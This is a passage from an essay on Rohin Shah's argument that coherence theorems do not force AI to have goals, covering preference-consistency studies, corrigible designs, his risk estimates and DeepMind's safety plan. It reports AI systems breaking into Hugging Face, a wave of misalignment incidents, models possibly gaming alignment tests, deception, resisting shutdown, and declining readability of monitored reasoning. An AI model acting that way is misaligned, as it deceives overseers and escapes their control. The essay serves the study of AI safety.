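As evidence, Yudkowsky cited the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He thought AI systems with arbitrary preferences over histories would have been too incoherent to carry it out. In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*, Arepo (2026) criticised the use of convergent instrumental subgoals to explain the attack, and argued that the idea is too poorly defined to have made real predictions.

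A commenter replied to Yudkowsky that the argument has two parts. The first is an explanation of why the agent cares about outcomes. The second is the claim that a sufficiently competent agent that cares about outcomes will seek resources and resist shutdown. Shah's point was that the argument needs both. The commenter said that training on outcomes is a valid way to supply the first part, and that companies already train AI this way, particularly on tasks where a computer can check the result. The commenter expected powerful AI to care almost exclusively about outcomes, but knew of no proof that it must, and thought Yudkowsky had tended to assume the first part without arguing for it.

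In *Foom and doom 2 technical alignment is hard*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes similarly describes Yudkowsky as expecting superintelligent AI to be a pure consequentialist by default, meaning that it would care only about outcomes. A reader of the post objected that Yudkowsky had never said exactly that. Yudkowsky's Arbital entry on optimised agents had already mentioned training, but as a way of removing waste, and what counts as waste depends on what the agent wants.

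A commenter on Shah's essay gave the example of a pretend stock market in a classroom, where the students don't care about finishing with lots of fake money and want the prices to show funny numbers such as 666. These students will pass up easy profits. Someone objected that they would soon run out of money, leaving the market to coherent traders. The commenter agreed that markets push in this direction, but replied that whether an AI system will care almost exclusively about outcomes is exactly what people disagree about.

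*A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* shows how much depends on that assumption. It considers an agent in a predictable world that values only the state at some final time, not the steps along the way. Such an agent can't value circular trades for their own sake. Even then, if it values all final states equally, every policy is optimal and the theorem rules none out.

Yudkowsky's argument seems strong for habits that lower the score but weaker for preferences that don't. A repair agent that prefers never to touch files outside its own folder loses no points unless touching them would help with the tests, so otherwise training would not select against the preference. The length of the tasks also matters. If each one lasts an afternoon, training rewards the agent for what it achieves by the evening, and caring about next year doesn't raise its score. Longer tasks would reward longer plans. These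 are all claims about how people train AI, so unlike the VNM theorem, they could be tested against evidence.

### Two measurements of coherence

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They described 500 outcomes in words and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred. They then fitted a utility to each outcome, allowing for some random variation, and checked how well these utilities predicted the model's other choices.

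The fit improved as models became larger and more capable. Circular preferences became rarer, and in the largest models fewer than 1% of the sets of three outcomes tested formed a cycle. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' values. When the researchers asked open-ended questions instead, the largest models chose the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

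This result is close to coherence in the VNM sense. The researchers fixed the list of outcomes in advance, so nobody can explain away a circular preference by redescribing the options, and the models could have failed the test. But the models mostly made their choices by answering questions. A model could rank 500 outcomes consistently and do nothing to bring any of them about, so the result is better evidence of consistent preferences than of goal-directed behaviour.

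Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use "coherence" in a different sense. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into bias, which is the same in every attempt, and variance, which changes from one attempt to the next. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 13 has an average squared error of 9, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but all of it comes from variance, so its incoherence is 1.

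Across the tasks and leading models tested, errors became more incoherent the longer a model spent reasoning and acting. The effect of model size varied between experiments, and in several settings larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones. These results are evidence against the idea that greater capability alone will soon make AI fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal. They are weaker evidence about systems that succeed, because a model that rarely errs can still have a high incoherence score if its few errors are scattered.

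The measure also does not distinguish goals from other regularities in behaviour. An agent that always takes the action beginning with "A" would make the same mistakes every time and so count as perfectly coherent. The randomly twitching robot would count as highly incoherent, although it perfectly maximises the utility function Shah built for it.

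## What the argument contributed to Shah's estimate of AI risk

In August 2019, Shah guessed that there was roughly a 90% chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by optimising against people, assuming no extra work by longtermists, people who give great weight to the long-term future. He considered himself more optimistic than other AI alignment researchers. His coherence argument, published eight months earlier, changed which designs he thought worth exploring but contributed little to the 90% estimate.

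### From mathematics to design choices

Shah followed his main essay with two more in January 2019. If AI will have goals only because people find goal-directed systems useful, not because a theorem requires it, people could look for equally useful designs without goals, or try to persuade developers that systems with goals are too dangerous. In *AI safety without goal-directed behavior*, Shah (2019) recalled that he had entered the field thinking the problem was to find the right utility function. The writing he had read usually assumed goals without saying so, which made the assumption hard to question.

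Shah still expected people to build goal-directed AI by default, and considered their reasons. The most obvious is economic, since people want AI to help them achieve their goals. He answered that this is a reason for the person and the AI to pursue a goal together, which doesn't require the AI to pursue it alone. For example, a person could decide each morning what the AI should do, and the AI could plan only for that day. He didn't claim that this would be safe. He also granted that when an AI is much more intelligent than its user, the user will probably do best to delegate most decisions to it.

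A system with goals can also find methods nobody has thought of, as when the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a 2016 game. Shah thought this was a good argument. As an alternative, he suggested an AI that learns how humans reason and then reasons for longer than a human could.

Reinforcement learning gives another reason to expect goals, because in theory the agent maximises its total reward for the rest of time. Shah replied that the agents of 2019 didn't do this. They repeated what had worked in training and usually failed in unfamiliar situations. They were also trained in episodes, and only rewards within the episode counted. Training an AI chief executive this way would require scoring many complete attempts at running a company, and a thousand five-year attempts would take 5,000 years of company time. Training on fragments might be enough if the system generalised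 well, but Shah didn't expect it to. He concluded that an AI executive would probably need some other method, which might not produce goals.

A reader objected that a trained agent might still care about what happens after its episode. Shah replied that training would select against an agent that gave up reward now to prepare for later. His reply doesn't cover an agent that earns high reward now because it expects to benefit later.

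The last reason is that the only generally intelligent agents we know of, humans and perhaps some animals, seem to have goals. Shah considered this weak evidence, since humans are a single case. Octopuses might be a second case, because their evolutionary history is very different. But evolution produced them all through blind search, and people could build AI differently.

### Three designs and Wei Dai's objections

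Shah proposed three kinds of AI that might do useful work without optimising for a single long-term goal:

- An AI that follows instructions with common sense. If you send it to fetch coffee, it won't stop you from changing your mind, even though a new instruction would prevent it from fetching the coffee. Shah thought such a system could learn human norms, which are probably much easier to infer than human values.
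- A corrigible AI, meaning roughly one that helps people to correct it or switch it off. Shah took this idea from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.
- A collection of AI services with limited tasks. One might spend an hour writing a plan, and another might spend an hour on the next step and leave instructions for whatever runs next. Each service could have a goal for its hour.

You can describe the first design as maximising "following a human's orders without doing anything that humans would reliably judge as crazy". Shah didn't want that version, because someone could reply that a small error in the goal would be catastrophic. He hoped that common sense could be part of how the system reasons. He didn't know how to build such a system and claimed only that nobody knew enough to rule it out.

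Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, asked whether Shah was more optimistic about these designs than about goal-directed ones. Dai was roughly equally pessimistic about both. He pointed out that theory about goal-directed agents already existed and might one day allow people to reason rigorously about their safety, while a theory of corrigibility would have to start from nothing. Goal-directed agents are also efficient without further work, so competition might push the alternatives towards imitating them. And designs that keep humans in charge inherit human weaknesses, such as vulnerability to manipulation.

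Shah mostly agreed that these were advantages, but he was more hopeful about the alternatives, "primarily because I'm generally optimistic about AI safety", and because the problems with goal-directed agents were well known. He thought an informal solution would very likely be good enough. On efficiency, he replied that a system with some chance of causing catastrophe is less efficient once you count that risk, so if developers recognise the danger, the alternatives don't have to be as efficient to compete. On human weaknesses, he asked where a goal would come from if not from humans.

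Dai answered that designers could tell the AI to do whatever idealised humans would want. Real humans might be corrupted before they thought of deferring to such an ideal. Shah accepted that a goal-directed AI might solve this problem and that it was unclear whether the alternatives could. He also agreed that corrigible agents were confusing to think about and called this the biggest drawback of his approach.

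Shah's hope for these designs came mainly from his general optimism, so the designs can't be the main source of that optimism.

### What the 90% covers

The estimate comes from AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* (2019), the transcript of an interview on 6 August. Shah first said "80 to 90%", then settled on 90%, though he felt this was far too confident about something nobody can predict. This was his view before taking other researchers' opinions into account. He was imagining that the AI safety field vanished but its existing work remained, along with conscientious AI researchers who would notice failures and fix them, so he was still counting on a good deal of ordinary safety work.

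Shah's estimate covers only extinction caused by AI systems pursuing goals that aren't ours. It leaves out other ways AI could ruin the future, such as people gradually handing the economy over to AI and losing control without ever being deceived, which Shah said still seemed "totally possible". Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, summarised his view in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism* as a 90% chance that AI systems will be safe, which is broader than what he had said. A reader asked in the comments how likely he thought a catastrophe without extinction was, such as AI permanently fixing values that people would regret, but this can't be worked out from the 90% figure.

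AI Impacts listed Shah's reasons in order of weight, starting with gradual development. He expected AI to fail in small ways before it could fail catastrophically, and he expected researchers to correct the underlying problems. His example was the large amount of fairness research that followed the discovery that AI systems were treating people unfairly. He thought that if AI did cause extinction, deception would almost certainly be involved, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system deceiving people. He also thought developers would have a strong reason to be careful, since extinction would kill them too.

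The interviewers suggested that researchers might fix only the symptoms, or mistake deception for an ordinary error. Shah thought the second was unlikely but had no particular argument against it.

His next reason, which he called "a lot sketchier", was that AI would probably become easier to understand as it improved, because it would learn concepts that humans also use, such as objects, causes and deception. For example, researchers might find a part of a neural network that detects whether one person in a conversation is deceiving another.

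Goal-directedness came last. In many arguments for AI risk, an AI consists of an objective and a general intelligence that can serve any objective. Shah doubted that real systems would fit this description well. Reinforcement learning seemed to give them a collection of habits that usually led to reward. He saw humans as similar, since they often change their goals and pursue convergent instrumental subgoals only to some extent. When an interviewer asked why this would make AI safer, Shah answered, "I don't know that it does". It mostly reduced his confidence in the existing arguments for risk.

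In the interview, Shah was guessing what training would produce, so even this reason differs somewhat from his essay's argument, which showed that intelligence doesn't logically require goals. He mentioned the essay separately, when explaining his disagreements with MIRI.

Shah did not expect AI to lack aims altogether. He gave a 30–40% chance that roughly current techniques would produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, within two decades. If they did, he thought there was about a 70% chance that the system would be a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for good ways to do things. He relied heavily on the example of evolution, which had produced humans who plan, though in January he had given the same example little weight as evidence that AI would have goals. He also agreed with one interviewer that a very powerful human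 could be dangerous without maximising any utility function.

Shah's estimate of AI risk seems to have depended heavily on AI developing gradually. He put the chance of doom at 70%, perhaps more, if AI went from below human level to vastly superhuman within a week. If doom here means the same outcome that his 90% estimate excludes, then for the overall risk to be 10%, the chance of such a jump could be at most 0.1 / 0.7, or about one in seven, even if gradual development carried no risk. Becoming certain of a sudden jump would have raised his estimate of the risk about sevenfold, from 10% to 70%. These are rough guesses, and he trusted the 70% even less than the others. He gave no comparable figure for learning that AI would be goal-directed.

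### A change of mind about deep reinforcement learning

Shah later came to think that powerful AI was more likely to be goal-directed than he had believed, though he still didn't consider this clear. He explained in a reply to Kosoy's review of his essay that he had once thought deep reinforcement learning (reinforcement learning with large neural networks) wouldn't lead to AGI by itself, but now gave it more of a chance. This change of mind didn't affect his proof.

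Kosoy had understood Shah to want AI without any goal-directedness, which he denied. He agreed that people would want AI to find actions with good long-term consequences, but thought it might not need to carry them out. Google Maps, for instance, plans routes without trying to acquire resources or avoid shutdown. Kosoy replied that Google Maps works only within a model that people have given it, whereas a generally intelligent planner would learn enough about the world to see the value of convergent instrumental subgoals. Kosoy also argued that having a human carry out the plan wouldn't make much difference, because someone who blindly follows a plan they can't understand is effectively an extension of the AI.

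In a long discussion of AI risk in November 2021, Shah told Yudkowsky he was in "violent agreement" that plans with a large effect on the world require reasoning about consequences, and that people would eventually build AI that makes such plans. He gave three reasons for remaining more optimistic than Yudkowsky. Partial safeguards, such as having humans carry out the plans, might keep people safe up to a higher level of AI intelligence. The AI might turn out to have good enough goals without much effort. And people would probably coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest actions.

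Yudkowsky objected that a plan powerful enough to save the world is dangerous if nobody understands it, no matter who carries it out. He asked for concrete examples of AI that could safely help with alignment. Shah suggested a system that describes in words what each part of a neural network detects, and another that searches for inputs that make an AI misbehave. Yudkowsky thought people might learn from better transparency that an AI was planning to kill everyone, but wouldn't learn how to build one that wasn't.

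Shah and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about how training generalises. Suppose people train an AI to answer online messages by scoring its replies, then ask it to design microscopic machines, a task on which they could never safely let it make mistakes. Yudkowsky expected its planning ability to carry over to the new task but not its willingness to accept correction. One reason was that MIRI had tried and failed to find a sensible way to give an AI goals that would let people shut it down but give it no reason to make them do so. Shah saw no strong reason to expect either success or failure.

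Shah told Ngo, another participant, "My plan is for the consequentialism to be aimed at good ends". In January 2019 he had recommended looking for designs that didn't optimise for a single long-term goal. Now he was mainly hoping that the AI's goals would be good, and the proof about coherence gives no reason to expect that.

### Shah's views at Google DeepMind

Shah now leads work on AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out a plan for preventing severe harm from AI, which they thought could become very powerful by 2030. They explicitly assumed that AI abilities would not jump suddenly while computing power and research effort grew gradually. This was the reason that carried the most weight in Shah's 2019 estimate. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up research.

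The plan allows for the possibility that AI will have goals. Its first line of defence is to train the AI not to pursue bad ones. In case that fails, the developer also monitors the AI and restricts its access, treating it like an employee who can't be trusted. The paper defines misalignment as an AI knowingly causing harm against its developer's intent. It uses "knowingly" broadly enough to include a learned bias, so a system could be misaligned without having a long-term goal.

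On 4 December 2025, Wiblin interviewed Shah for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice. Shah said he knew of no compelling argument that AI would be catastrophically misaligned by default. He thought the arguments made this plausible enough to justify his work, but not likely. He had objected to the coherence argument on similar grounds.

Shah thought companies might run reinforcement learning on tasks that last a week or a month, but not a year. He would therefore expect an AI to learn to get a high score within that time, cheating if necessary. Taking over the world would require much longer-term goals. He admitted that deception learned on short tasks might carry over to long ones. He also said that the good behaviour of current models was little evidence about future ones, because the problems that worried him begin when humans can no longer follow what an AI is doing.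 An AI might also behave well until it was powerful enough to take over.

His confidence in gradual progress also affects how far ahead he plans. In *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, he says his team usually looks between three months and five years ahead, rather than trying to work out how to align superintelligence first. This makes sense if today's problems resemble those of the next few generations of AI, but would be a serious mistake otherwise.

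Some of Shah's earlier doubts look dated after events in 2026. His 2019 description of agents that merely repeat what worked in training doesn't fit the AI systems that broke into Hugging Face in July. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, reported on 25 September that OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed their reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. Shah was arguably right that companies would need more than reinforcement learning, since they first train their models on large amounts of text. But his suggestion that whatever they added might produce capable agents without goals now looks less promising. These incidents are weaker evidence against his 2025 view, because an AI can carry out an attack without ambitions that last for years.

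AI failed visibly and the companies changed what they were doing, roughly as Shah had predicted in 2019. However, Cotra warned that it is hard to tell whether training has made models safer or only taught them to do well on alignment tests. If the latter is true, the companies are fixing symptoms, as Shah's interviewers had feared.

Shah has also become concerned about whether problems will stay visible. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of deception. According to Wiblin, Shah's median estimate in December 2025 was that reading the reasoning would remain useful for another four or five years. In September 2026, he and his colleague Anca Dragan published an essay with the DeepMind Institute urging developers to preserve readable reasoning. 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese news report, says they found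 a worrying decline in the transparency of reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. They thought competition could weaken companies' incentives to keep reasoning readable and that regulation could help. In 2019, Shah had doubted that competition would push developers to build more powerful AI despite safety failures.
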